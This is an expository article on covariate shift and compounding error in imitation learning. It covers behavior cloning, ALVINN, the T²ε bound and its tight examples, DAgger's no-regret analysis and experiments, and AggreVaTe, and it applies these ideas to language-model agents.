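# Covariate shift in imitation learning, and training on the learner's own mistakes

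## Learning to act by copying an expert

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by copying an expert, human or machine. It is useful when a skill is easier to demonstrate than to describe. Most adults can drive a car, for example, but hardly any could write down the rules they follow when steering, so it is easier to record their driving than to program it. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls this "programming by demonstration". Developers now use it to train robots, as well as language models that write text and operate software. Its characteristic weakness is that the system learns from situations the demonstrator reached, but then has to cope with the ones it reaches by itself.

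Suppose a person drives a car while a computer records images from a camera behind the windshield, along with the steering angle at the moment of each image. An engineer trains a neural network to predict the angle from the image, then lets the network steer. The person is the *expert*, or teacher, a role that a planning program or a stronger model can also fill. The network is the *learner*, or student. The situation it faces at a given moment is the *state*, here whatever the camera image shows of the road, and the steering angle it chooses is its *action*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action given what the system has observed. The driver has a policy, though nobody can inspect it directly, and the network is an attempt to copy it. One drive produces a *trajectory*, or rollout, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The number of steps in it is the *horizon*,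 T. At ten images per second, a ten-minute drive has T = 6,000.

Training a network on recorded pairs like these is called *behavior cloning*. It is ordinary supervised learning, like fitting a classifier to labeled photographs. The goal is to find the available policy whose actions differ least, on average, from the expert's in the recordings. Nobody has to define good driving, and the car doesn't have to be driven during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the method can also use all the tools researchers have built for supervised learning.

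### Why a good predictor can drive badly

George Hotz founded comma.ai, a company that makes a driver-assistance system, on this plan. In *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023), he recalled that the first model could not keep straight on a highway. It drove for perhaps ten seconds and then drifted to one side of the lane. Yet he noted that such a model is easy to train and makes very small errors on recordings held back from training. Bagnell describes the same puzzle in a driving video game and rules out the usual explanations. A linear predictor is adequate for the game, so the problem is not that the predictor is too simple. Its error on held-out examples is close to its error on the training examples, so it has not just memorized them. Training on more data does not keep the car on the road either.

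Copying an expert runs into trouble because the guarantees of supervised learning assume that examples are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same source, in training and in use. This assumption does little harm for a photograph classifier, because mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change which photograph comes next. But a steering policy's output moves the car, and the car's new position determines what the camera picks up next. If the network steers a little differently from the person, the next image comes from a slightly different place on the road, and the recordings may hold few or no images from there.

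*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes this problem using d(π), the state distribution at each step, averaged over the T steps for which a policy π runs. Behavior cloning minimizes the learner's disagreement with the expert averaged over d(expert), but how well the car drives depends on the disagreement averaged over d(learner). One cannot simply calculate d(learner) and train on that instead, because it changes whenever the policy changes, and when the environment's dynamics are unknown, the only way to sample from it is to run the policy.

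*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states seen in training and the states the learner meets when it acts. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input. The correct action in each state has not changed. An experienced driver would know what to do with two wheels on the shoulder, but the recordings do not include that situation.

A small shift can grow as the cloned policy makes mistakes. The first mistake moves the car to an unusual position, where the images are less familiar and a second mistake is more likely, and the second moves it further out. This growth in total error is called *compounding error*. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's states. If mistakes didn't affect later states, we would expect about Tε mistakes over T steps. With compounding error, the expected number grows with the square of T in the worst case.

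Hotz explains the problem more mechanically. Each steering command is slightly off, and the car's position depends on the sum of these errors. If the errors are biased to one side, which he says they almost always are in practice, the sum keeps growing. Even if they are uncorrelated, it drifts without limit. The car stays in its lane only if later errors cancel earlier ones, so some part of the system must measure the accumulated drift and steer against it. In the first version of comma.ai's software, a second model located the lane lines, and the program subtracted a multiple of the car's offset from the first model's steering angle. This worked, but it relied on a hand-made definition of "lane" that the company then spent years trying to remove.

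A network's actions can also affect its later inputs while the car stays in its lane. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) considers a car approaching a yellow light, driven by a network that receives its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one instant is nearly always braking at the next, so the network comes to rely on the previous action to predict the current one. When it then brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input, and it keeps braking. Earlier researchers had blamed this latching on a confusion of cause and effect. Spencer and colleagues reply that the network in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, and that cloning would have found the right rule with unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the errors to limited data, or to a network that cannot represent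 the expert's policy, and argue that the errors concentrate in the states that the feedback leads to. This makes latching another case of covariate shift, and explains why a low error on held-out recordings is poor evidence of good driving.

Bagnell gives two reasons not to collect data for every possible road position. The set of possible images is enormous, and a given type of network may be unable to handle all of them well. It is more efficient to find out where the learner actually goes. Data are *on-policy* if they come from states the learner itself reached, and *off-policy* if they come from states some other policy reached, as the expert's own recordings do. If the learner steers while the expert records the correct steering angle at each moment, the data are on-policy even though the expert supplies every answer. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the best-known method that collects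 data this way.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

The problem is about as old as the method. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) presented a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University, along a 400-meter path through the campus woods at half a meter per second. Pomerleau trained this first network on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes instead of a human's driving. Each scene was labeled with the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. Since the scenes showed the road at many positions and angles, the training set included examples of steering back to the center. He foresaw that a network trained by a live human driver would need examples of how to recover from a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

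He still switched to human drivers, because the synthetic scenes took hours to generate and matched real roads badly. For instance, a network trained on gentle synthetic curves failed on a sharp real one. A person now drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the current camera image and steering direction. As expected, the better the person drove, the fewer examples of recovery the network got, because a good driver stays near the middle of the road and the camera never records a return from the edge.

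Pomerleau used software to create these examples from the camera images. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes shifting each image sideways to make 14 more, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a meter, so that the van appeared off-center. The software moved pixels near the bottom of the image, which show the nearest stretch of road, further than those near the top to keep the perspective right. Each shifted image then needed a new steering direction, which the driver had never given. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau calculates it by finding the point a fixed distance ahead toward which the person was steering, then working out the direction that would bring the displaced van to that point. That version also rotated the images by up to six degrees either way.

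The original image and its 14 variants replaced 15 older examples in a pool of 200, the network trained once on the whole pool, and the cycle began again. The pool also kept the network from losing its ability to handle curves during a long straight stretch of road. After about 50 cycles, or five minutes of driving, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour for up to half a mile at a time, on dirt roads, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway. Neither paper compares this network with one trained without the shifted images, so the only evidence that those images helped is Pomerleau's reasoning and the fact that the van stayed on the road.

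The reasoning is good, but it depends on the simple geometry of steering. When the camera is displaced, a formula can generate both the unfamiliar state and the correct action, so no expert is needed. Even in driving, this approach has limits. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a modern version of the shifted images at comma.ai, in which software estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image and redraws the scene from wherever the learner has steered. The redrawn picture becomes unreliable beyond about four meters of displacement. It also treats other cars as fixed, whereas a real driver would react to someone swerving toward them. The worst problem is that the visual flaws grow with the displacement, so a network can learn to predict the correction from the flaws, which are absent on a real road.

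### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model trained on human text is also a behavior cloner. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) defines the state as the initial context plus all the tokens so far. In training, the model predicts each next token of a text that somebody else wrote, so every state it sees is the author's. In use, it continues text that it has written itself. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further on chosen examples of good answers, and of training on transcripts of an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that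 repair software over as many as 80 turns. There the shift has two sources, since a wrong edit changes the code the agent is working on, and the agent's own earlier reasoning and commands remain part of its input. In one of their examples, the student model spent its first 29 turns failing to find the bug, and it had to continue from that record. A car sees a familiar road again once it is back in the middle of the lane, whereas an agent's transcript still contains the mistake after the agent has corrected it. Research on agents now describes the problem in the vocabulary of the driving work. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) contrasts the teacher's states with the student's, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) does so for agents that operate websites.

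Plain cloning is still the dominant practice, Foster and colleagues observe, in part because an expert who can be consulted during training is often expensive or unavailable. We also can't tell from Hotz's ten seconds on the highway how a far larger network will do on a different task. The remaining questions are how bad the problem is, what fixes it, and whether the fix is applied to the agents now working in codebases and web browsers.

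## Why copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length

That a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of T is a theorem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved it for tasks in which every step costs something between 0 and 1. A cost of 1 might stand for a step that the car spends off the road, or simply for a step in which the learner does something the expert would not have done. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the probability that learner and expert choose different actions in a state drawn at random from the expert's trajectories. If J is a policy's expected total cost over T steps, then

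J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The inequality holds for any environment and any cost in that range, even a cost that nobody has specified. An engineer can therefore apply it knowing only T and the error rate on recordings held back from training.

The proof has three steps. Suppose the expert and the learner drive separate cars from the same starting point, and chance events such as gusts of wind affect both cars in the same way. As long as the learner picks the expert's actions, the cars stay in the same state and receive the same penalties. The learner can do worse than the expert only once they disagree, and their first disagreement must happen in a state that the expert has also reached. An error rate measured on the expert's states is therefore useful, although it doesn't cover anything that happens after that disagreement.

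1. Suppose the error rate is ε at every step. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that the two have disagreed by step t is at most tε.
2. After the first disagreement we assume the worst, which is that the learner pays 1 at every step where the expert would have paid 0. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most tε.
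3. Adding this up over the whole task gives ε + 2ε + … + Tε, which is T(T + 1)ε/2, or roughly half of T²ε.

The bound is the full T²ε because the errors may all come early. Since ε is an average over T steps, if every error falls on the first step, the chance of a mistake there is Tε, and the whole task is still ahead. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, reached the same bound at about the same time with a shorter argument. At most a fraction Tε of trajectories contain any disagreement with the expert, and no trajectory can lose more than T, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

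### A worked example

Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step on the expert's states. In one task of T steps, the learner recovers at the step after a mistake, so each mistake adds a loss of 1 and the expected total loss is Tε. In another, the learner never recovers from its first mistake, so that step and every later step add a loss of 1. The expected loss at step t is then the probability of at least one mistake in the first t steps, 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and the expected total loss is the sum of this over all T steps.

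| Steps (T) | Extra cost if back on track at the next step | Extra cost if the first mistake is permanent | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 5,003 | 36,000 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 doubles the expected number of bad steps in the first task and nearly quadruples it in the second. In the second task, the chance of making any mistake rises from 9.5% to 18.1%, and a mistake spoils about twice as many steps on average.

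The last row is the ten-minute drive at ten images per second. A car that recovers at once spends 0.6 seconds in the wrong place. A car that cannot recover makes its first mistake after 100 seconds on average and spends more than eight of the ten minutes off the road. The networks driving the two cars would have the same score on held-out recordings.

The bound in that row is true but useless, because the total cost over 6,000 steps cannot exceed 6,000. The cost can grow with the square of T when Tε is well below 1, so that most attempts contain no mistake. On much longer tasks, nearly every attempt contains a mistake, and the cost can only grow in proportion to T.

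### Two tasks that show the bound is tight

Ross and Bagnell constructed a three-state task that comes close to the upper bound, which shows that the bound is not far too pessimistic. Sokolov (2018) works through it for students in *Behavioral Cloning*. The expert starts in the first state, moves to the second and stays there, never visiting the third. The learner copies the expert perfectly in the second state, but in the first it picks the wrong action with probability Tε. Since the first state accounts for only one step in T, the learner's error rate on the expert's states is Tε × 1/T = ε. The wrong action leads to the third state, where the learner keeps choosing wrongly until the task ends. It therefore makes T mistakes with probability Tε, or T²ε on average, while the expert makes none. Behavior cloning could well return this policy, because the policy's actions in the third state don't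 affect its score on the expert's data.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call this task LOOP and add a second, CLIFF, in which a single wrong step leads to a state with no exit. In LOOP the loss comes from the learner's further errors, whereas in CLIFF correct actions after the fall don't help. They also prove that, for the whole family of methods that compare learner and expert only in states from the expert's recordings, there are tasks on which a policy can match the expert to within ε in those states and still fall short by an amount of order T²ε.

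LOOP could seem contrived because it packs all of the learner's errors into a single step. Matti Kääriäinen presented an example at a 2006 workshop in which the errors are spread evenly and the learner can affect only its own next input. A program reads a sentence and labels each word 1 if it belongs to a name and 0 if not. It predicts each label from the current word and the previous label. In training, the previous label is always correct, but in use it is the program's own prediction.

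Sokolov derives the number of mistakes for a simple case. Suppose the sentence contains no names, so that every correct label is 0, and the program gets the first one right. It has learned to repeat the previous label, except that with probability ε it switches to the other one. On the training data, this gives an error rate of exactly ε. In use, a switch takes the program from 0 to 1, and it then keeps writing 1 until it happens to switch again. After t further words, the probability that it is on the wrong label is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Summing this for t from 1 to T gives the expected number of mistakes:

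T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

Ross and colleagues reproduce this formula in the DAgger paper as evidence that the bound is tight. With ε = 0.001, it gives 4.7 mistakes at T = 100 and 17.7 at T = 200. Both are a little below the figures for a permanent mistake, because a second switch undoes the first. For small ε, the formula is close to T(T + 1)ε/2. For very long sentences, it approaches T/2, because the program's labels are eventually right only half the time. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, give T/2 as the approximation for small ε, but that cannot be right for a sentence of fixed length, because the number of mistakes falls to zero as ε does.

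The blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* describes how to avoid this problem in labeling by training a separate predictor for each position, which reads the whole sentence but ignores the other labels. If the predictors have an average error rate of ε, they make Tε mistakes in total, because no prediction becomes an input to another. The post credits Kääriäinen with the argument that when predictors do rely on neighboring labels, mistakes grow with the square of T in the worst case. A steering policy can't ignore its earlier predictions in this way, because they determine where the car is and therefore what the camera shows.

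### What the bound leaves open

In real tasks, a mistake rarely ruins everything after it. Ross and colleagues also tested programs that read handwritten words one letter at a time. A program that looked at each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when they added the previous letter as an input, using the correct letter in training and the program's own prediction in use. Kääriäinen's example has the same setup, but here it helped, probably because the image of the next letter contains plenty of information, so a wrong guess has little effect on later predictions.

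Spencer and colleagues classify imitation problems by when the worst case applies, assuming unlimited data. If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough data brings both ε and T²ε to zero. If it can't, some error will always remain, and the extra cost depends on whether the expert ever visits the states that the learner's errors lead to. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on the states it visits is at most Cε, and the extra cost is at most TCuε. Here u, the task's *recoverability*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, C = 10 and u = 1, this bound is 10, compared with 1,000 for T²ε. But if the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the extra cost. Spencer and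 colleagues conclude that error of order T²ε is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can query the expert again.

The theorem also takes ε as given, so finding how many demonstrations an engineer needs to reach a certain ε requires a separate analysis. For the theorem to guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, ε must be at most 1/T², or one error in 10,000 at T = 100 and one in a million at T = 1,000. If the learner always recovers at the next step, ε only needs to be at most 1/T, or one error in 100 at T = 100 and one in 1,000 at T = 1,000.

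ε is also not always a good measure of how much a disagreement matters. Syed and Schapire consider an expert who chooses at random between two equally good actions. A learner that always picks the same one will disagree with the expert half the time and lose nothing. Ross and Bagnell avoid this case by assuming an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Without that assumption, Syed and Schapire proved a weaker general guarantee, that the loss is at most 2√ε × T², which is 63 times as large as ε × T² when ε = 0.001. For an expert who is close to optimal, they proved a bound with ε in place of √ε, but with T³ in place of T².

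A network almost never exactly reproduces a continuous action such as a steering angle. If any difference counts as an error, ε is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful. One can instead measure the size of the difference, but the error can then grow faster than T². *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, a 2026 paper, proves that a small error in continuous control can grow exponentially with T.

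### More demonstrations of the same good driving

Recording more expert demonstrations reduces T²ε as long as ε keeps falling, but it may not help in the states where the learner gets into trouble. If a driver touches the shoulder once in 100,000 steps, a million recorded steps will contain about ten examples of getting off it. A better driver will provide even fewer, as with Pomerleau's van.

Ross and colleagues saw this happen in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The learner was a linear controller that set the steering five times a second from a small version of the screen image. The researchers trained it on up to 20 laps, each supplying about 1,000 examples, and counted its falls per lap. The cloned controller fell off about as often after 20 laps of training data as it did at the start.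 The researchers explain that most of the person's laps were very similar, and that extra laps did not teach the controller to recover from its own mistakes.

The other game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The researchers added 5,000 examples of its play at a time, for 20 rounds, and measured how far the cloned player got through each stage. The distance stopped improving here too, because the cloned player sometimes failed to jump in time and got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its play never showed how to get out of that position, and adding more of it would not have helped.

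## DAgger: asking the expert about states the learner reaches

An engineer can supply the examples that the cloned Mario lacked by letting it play until it gets stuck and recording the move that the planner would make from there. Three earlier methods also trained on states that the learner had helped to reach. SEARN, the algorithm in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, starts with a policy that reads the correct answers off the training data. In each round, a newly trained classifier takes over a small random share of the decisions. The proof requires a share of 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, which is about nine million rounds at T = 100. Larger shares work in practice, but SEARN also has to try every possible action in every state and play out the rest of the task to measure the resulting loss, which is far easier when processing a sentence than when driving a car.

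Ross and Bagnell proposed the other two methods in 2010. *Forward training* trains a separate policy for each step, using the expert's actions in the states that the earlier policies reach. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of state it will face, so errors don't compound. But the ten-minute drive would need 6,000 policies, and if training stopped early, the remaining steps would have no policy. *SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the expert choosing every action and, in each round, transfers part of the expert's share of the choices to a new policy. At every step, the finished controller picks at random among all the trained policies, including the poor early ones.

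### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to produce a single ordinary policy instead. Round i has five steps:

1. Mix the expert with the current learner. At each moment of this round's runs, the expert's action controls the car with probability βᵢ, and the learner's action controls it otherwise.
2. Run the mixture for one or more trajectories of T steps and record every state.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action it would take there.
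4. Add the labeled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

After N rounds, the engineer returns whichever policy did best in validation.

The labels in step 3 don't control the car. It is as if the person were turning a steering wheel connected only to the recorder while the learner drives toward the shoulder. The dataset then includes states near the shoulder, labeled with the steering angle that leads away from it.

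The mixing weight β is usually 1 in the first round, which makes that round plain behavior cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 in every later round. An engineer can instead lower it gradually, for example by halving it each round, because early policies make mistakes that later ones won't, and labels for the states those mistakes lead to are mostly wasted. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

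Old data stay useful because the right action in a state doesn't depend on who reached it. They also keep the learner from forgetting how to drive in the middle of the road while it trains on states near the edge, much as Pomerleau's pool of images preserved examples of curves. To choose among the trained policies, the engineer has to run each one and compare it with the expert in the states that policy reaches, because a low error on the expert's own laps is as misleading here as it is for cloning. Bagnell adds that keeping the last policy is often good enough.

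### Why one of the policies must do well on its own states

Each new policy reaches somewhat different states from those in its training data, so it isn't obvious that this loop ever produces a policy that does well on the states it reaches. The proof that it does comes from *online learning*, a branch of machine learning in which the examples need not come from a fixed source. In each round, the learner chooses a policy before seeing that round's loss function, which assigns a loss to every policy it could have chosen. The loss function may change in any way between rounds, and an opponent may even choose it to do the most harm.

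Nobody can guarantee a low total loss under those conditions, so researchers compare the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, the single policy that would have had the lowest total loss if used in every round. The average *regret* after N rounds, γ_N, is the learner's average loss minus that policy's. An algorithm is *no-regret* if γ_N shrinks to zero (or below) as N grows, whatever the losses are.

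To apply this to imitation, let the loss of a policy in round i be its rate of disagreement with the expert in the states that round i's policy reaches. Suppose for simplicity that the expert only labels and never drives. The loss of round i's own policy is then its error rate on its own states, which is the quantity that cloning leaves uncontrolled. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. By the definition of regret,

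average over the N rounds of each policy's error rate on its own states = ε_N + γ_N.

Since the smallest of N numbers is never larger than their average, at least one of the N policies errs at a rate of at most ε_N + γ_N in the states it reaches itself. With enough rounds, γ_N becomes negligible. As Bagnell puts it, either the pooled data become too hard for any available policy to fit, or one of the policies along the way imitates the expert well. If the expert is sometimes in control, the recorded states differ slightly from those the learner would reach alone, and the bound needs an extra term. That term also becomes negligible if β shrinks by a constant factor each round.

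DAgger picks the policy that best fits all the data so far, a strategy known as *follow the leader*, whose regret does not always vanish. Suppose the learner has only two policies to choose from. One drifts onto the left shoulder and does the wrong thing there, but would do the right thing on the right shoulder. The other does the reverse. Running the left-drifting policy adds left-shoulder states to the data, and these favor the right-drifting policy. Running that one adds right-shoulder states, which favor the first policy again. The policy that is driving is always wrong, but each policy is wrong in only about half of the pooled states, so the regret stays near one half forever.

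Ross and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward everywhere like a bowl as the policy's parameters change. The pooled data then have one best-fitting policy. After N batches, another batch changes that policy by only about 1/N, so successive policies become nearly identical and reach nearly the same states. Squared error with a penalty on large weights meets this condition for a linear controller, but a simple count of disagreements does not. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) proved that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret in general when the learner must choose from a fixed class of policies that may not include the expert's. They note that earlier work had overlooked this, and their own method avoids the problem by using policies from outside the class. The loss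 of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters either, so the proof by Ross and colleagues doesn't cover the learners that most people now train. Bagnell responds that the approach works remarkably well in practice even without strong convexity.

If each round includes unlimited runs, DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to T to bring the error rate within about 1/T of ε_N. With only a few runs per round, the general proof requires a number of rounds proportional to T². SMILe's proof requires slightly more than T² rounds even with unlimited data.

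### From an error rate to a cost

Let η be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches. To see how much these errors hurt performance, we consider a run of T steps in which the learner drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Lowering t from T to 0, one step at a time, turns the learner's run into the expert's in T swaps.

Consider the swap at step t. The learner has driven the first t − 1 steps both before and after the swap, so the car arrives at step t in one of the learner's own states. The expert drives everything after step t in both cases. Only the action at step t can differ. If learner and expert agree on it, the swap changes nothing. If they disagree, the learner's action can add at most u to the cost, where u is the recoverability of the task. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most u times the chance of a disagreement there. Adding up the T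 swaps gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTη.

The best of DAgger's policies has η ≤ ε_N + γ_N, so with enough rounds its extra cost is at most about uTε_N. The proof of the T²ε bound for cloning assumes the worst about everything after the first disagreement, because nothing is known about how the learner behaves off the expert's path. With DAgger, the error rate already covers the states that the learner's earlier mistakes lead to.

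Recoverability is defined using *cost-to-go*, the expected cost of taking some action now and letting the expert finish the task. A task is recoverable with constant u if, in every state the learner reaches, no action's cost-to-go exceeds that of the expert's action by more than u. If an expert needs five steps to bring a drifting car back into its lane, and each step out of the lane costs 1, then u is about 5. With u = 5, T = 1,000 and η = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 5. In the two small tasks from Swamy and colleagues, u is 1 for LOOP, where the expert returns to the right state in one move, and about T for CLIFF, where even the expert can't climb back up.

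When u is close to T, uTε_N becomes T²ε_N, and the advantage over cloning disappears. Suppose a learner drives off a cliff at the first step in one run out of 100 and agrees with the expert at every other step, including those after the fall, when the only option is to go straight. With T = 1,000, it makes one mistake per 100,000 steps, measured on its own states, but the expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is T² times the error rate. Swamy and colleagues prove that in tasks like this an error rate of κ in a single state can lead to a cost of order κT², even if the expert labels every state. To keep the extra cost proportional to T, the learner's error rate would have to fall as T grew.

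The same limit applies to the amount of interaction DAgger needs. In the analysis by Foster and colleagues, DAgger's loss after n episodes is proportional to uT/n, which is no better than the classical T²/n for cloning once u is near T. However, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that one variant of DAgger, in which the expert labels whole trajectories, requires no more data than cloning even without recoverability.

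u also depends on what counts as a cost. If the only cost is disagreeing with the expert, u is never more than 1, because an expert who takes over has no further disagreements. DAgger therefore keeps the number of disagreements to about Tε_N in any task that meets its other conditions. Next to a cliff, though, the number of disagreements is a poor measure of how well the car is driving.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

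DAgger needs an expert that can answer in any state the learner reaches. A planning program can do this, and so can a stronger model that labels the steps of a language-model agent, as in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. This is much harder for a person. Spencer and colleagues point out that a human labeling data for a moving vehicle has to give quick steering commands without seeing them take effect. The learner must also be allowed to make its mistakes, either in the real world or in a good simulator.

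The bound is useful only if ε_N is small. This term measures how well a single policy can copy the expert in all the states that any of the N policies reached, including the shoulders and ditches from early rounds. It can be larger than the ε of plain cloning, which covers only the states the expert visits. For example, a simple controller may be able to learn gentle corrections in the middle of the lane or sharp ones at the edge, but not both.

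Suppose that T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and ε_N = 0.01, ten times as large as ε. With u = 1, DAgger's bound is 10, against 1,000 for cloning. With u = 100, both bounds are 1,000. DAgger's bound is smaller only if uε_N is less than Tε. Either method may do better than its worst-case bound on a real task, but the bounds show that DAgger can lose its advantage if the wider range of states is too hard to learn.

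More computation won't necessarily reduce ε_N. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) divides a learner's shortfall into error from imperfect training, from too few demonstrations, and from having no policy in the class that matches the expert. No algorithm can remove the last kind without changing the class. It can also arise when the expert sees more than the learner. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the expert planner read the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the recent screen images.

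The training loss also has to penalize the right errors. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with an expert who sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner trained to match the average action flew straight into the tree. DAgger's corrections didn't help, because the expert's labels for the new states also mixed left and right, and the learner averaged those too. The drone got through the forest with a loss that rewarded swerving in either direction. The theorem doesn't cover this failure, since it only applies to learners that can achieve a low error on the pooled data, and a learner that averages left and right cannot.

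### Results in two games and in handwriting

In Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained cloning, SMILe and DAgger on the same number of labels, collected over one lap per round for 20 rounds. DAgger's expert drove only in the first round. After 5 rounds, DAgger's controller almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Bagnell says the cloned controller fell off three or four times per lap. All three methods also used the same linear controller, so the improvement came from which states the human expert labeled.

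SMILe's controller still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to its random choices. Each new policy received a tenth of the share that the expert still held, so the first policy, a plain clone, ended up with the largest weight. After removing the expert's remaining share and rescaling the weights, the clone makes about 11% of the steering decisions and the newest policy only 1.5%. At five decisions per second, the clone, which is the worst of the policies, steers about once every two seconds.

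The kart test was favorable to DAgger in one respect, because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so a single mistake does little harm. The test also suggests that DAgger can work with far fewer rounds than the theory requires. A lap takes about 1,000 steps, so the proof would require on the order of 1,000 rounds or more, but 15 were enough.

Super Mario Bros. was harder. Mario had 60 seconds to get through stages that averaged about 4,250 units long, while avoiding enemies and gaps. Under DAgger, the learner got stuck against obstacles just as the cloned player had, but the planner then labeled those states with the moves that would free Mario. After 20 rounds, DAgger's player covered about 3,000 units per stage, roughly 70% of the average length. It did better than cloning, SMILe and every SEARN setting tested, but evidently still failed to finish many stages.

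The researchers also tested the mixing weight in this game. Halving β each round gave a slightly greater average distance, 3,030 compared with 2,980 when the planner played only in the first round. The researchers suggest that a learner without help spent much of the early rounds in the same spot, producing thousands of nearly identical examples, whereas an occasional move by the planner freed Mario to collect more varied ones. When the planner helped for longer, with β falling by only 10% per round, learning was much slower, and the learner was still improving when the experiment ended.

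In the handwriting test, which used about 6,600 words, the correct letters served as the expert. DAgger trained the program with its own guess for the previous letter as input, instead of the correct letter. This raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%, eliminating about 12% of the errors. A wrong guess does little damage in this task, so a version of SEARN that replaces its whole policy every round did about as well as DAgger, though that version was unstable in Super Mario Bros.

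### When some mistakes cost more than others

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how DAgger can go badly wrong when a car drives near a cliff, because it treats all disagreements with the expert alike. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert would simply go straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner that can't copy the expert perfectly on the difficult road might therefore reduce its total number of disagreements by driving off the cliff.

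Their alternative is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which trains on the expert's cost-to-go instead of the expert's action. In each run, the learner drives up to a randomly chosen step and then tries an action, possibly a bad one. The expert takes over and finishes the task, and the engineer records the total cost from that step on. Each run yields one example, made up of a state, a time, an action and a cost. The engineer adds it to the earlier examples and trains a policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, for instance by predicting the cost of each available action and taking the one with the lowest prediction. Actions that put the expert in a hopeless position get a high cost, so the learner avoids the edge even if it often disagrees with the expert about small things.

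With a no-regret learner, the extra cost approaches at most Tε_class, where ε_class is the average amount by which the best policy in the class raises the cost-to-go above that of the best action. The bound has no factor u because ε_class already measures each mistake by its consequences. A policy that sometimes drives over the cliff will still have a large ε_class, but AggreVaTe tries to minimize that quantity, whereas DAgger minimizes a count of errors in which driving over the cliff counts the same as any other error.

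Costs are useful when the learner can't avoid some mistakes and a few of them are much worse than the rest. If it can copy the expert everywhere, it makes no mistakes and the costs don't matter. Costs also help when several actions are equally good. Passing a tree on the left or on the right has the same low cost, and flying into it has a high one, so a drone that picks the lowest-cost action has no reason to average the two directions.

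This information takes a lot of work to collect, however. DAgger gets a label for every state in a run, but AggreVaTe gets only one per run, and the expert has to complete the task each time. With T = 1,000, collecting 1,000 examples takes one run with DAgger and 1,000 with AggreVaTe. Ross and Bagnell suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger first and refining it with AggreVaTe. In tasks such as labeling text, a program can often calculate the expert's remaining cost directly, which mostly removes the problem. SEARN users had long taken this shortcut instead of playing out the learner's current policy, and the 2014 analysis justified it theoretically.

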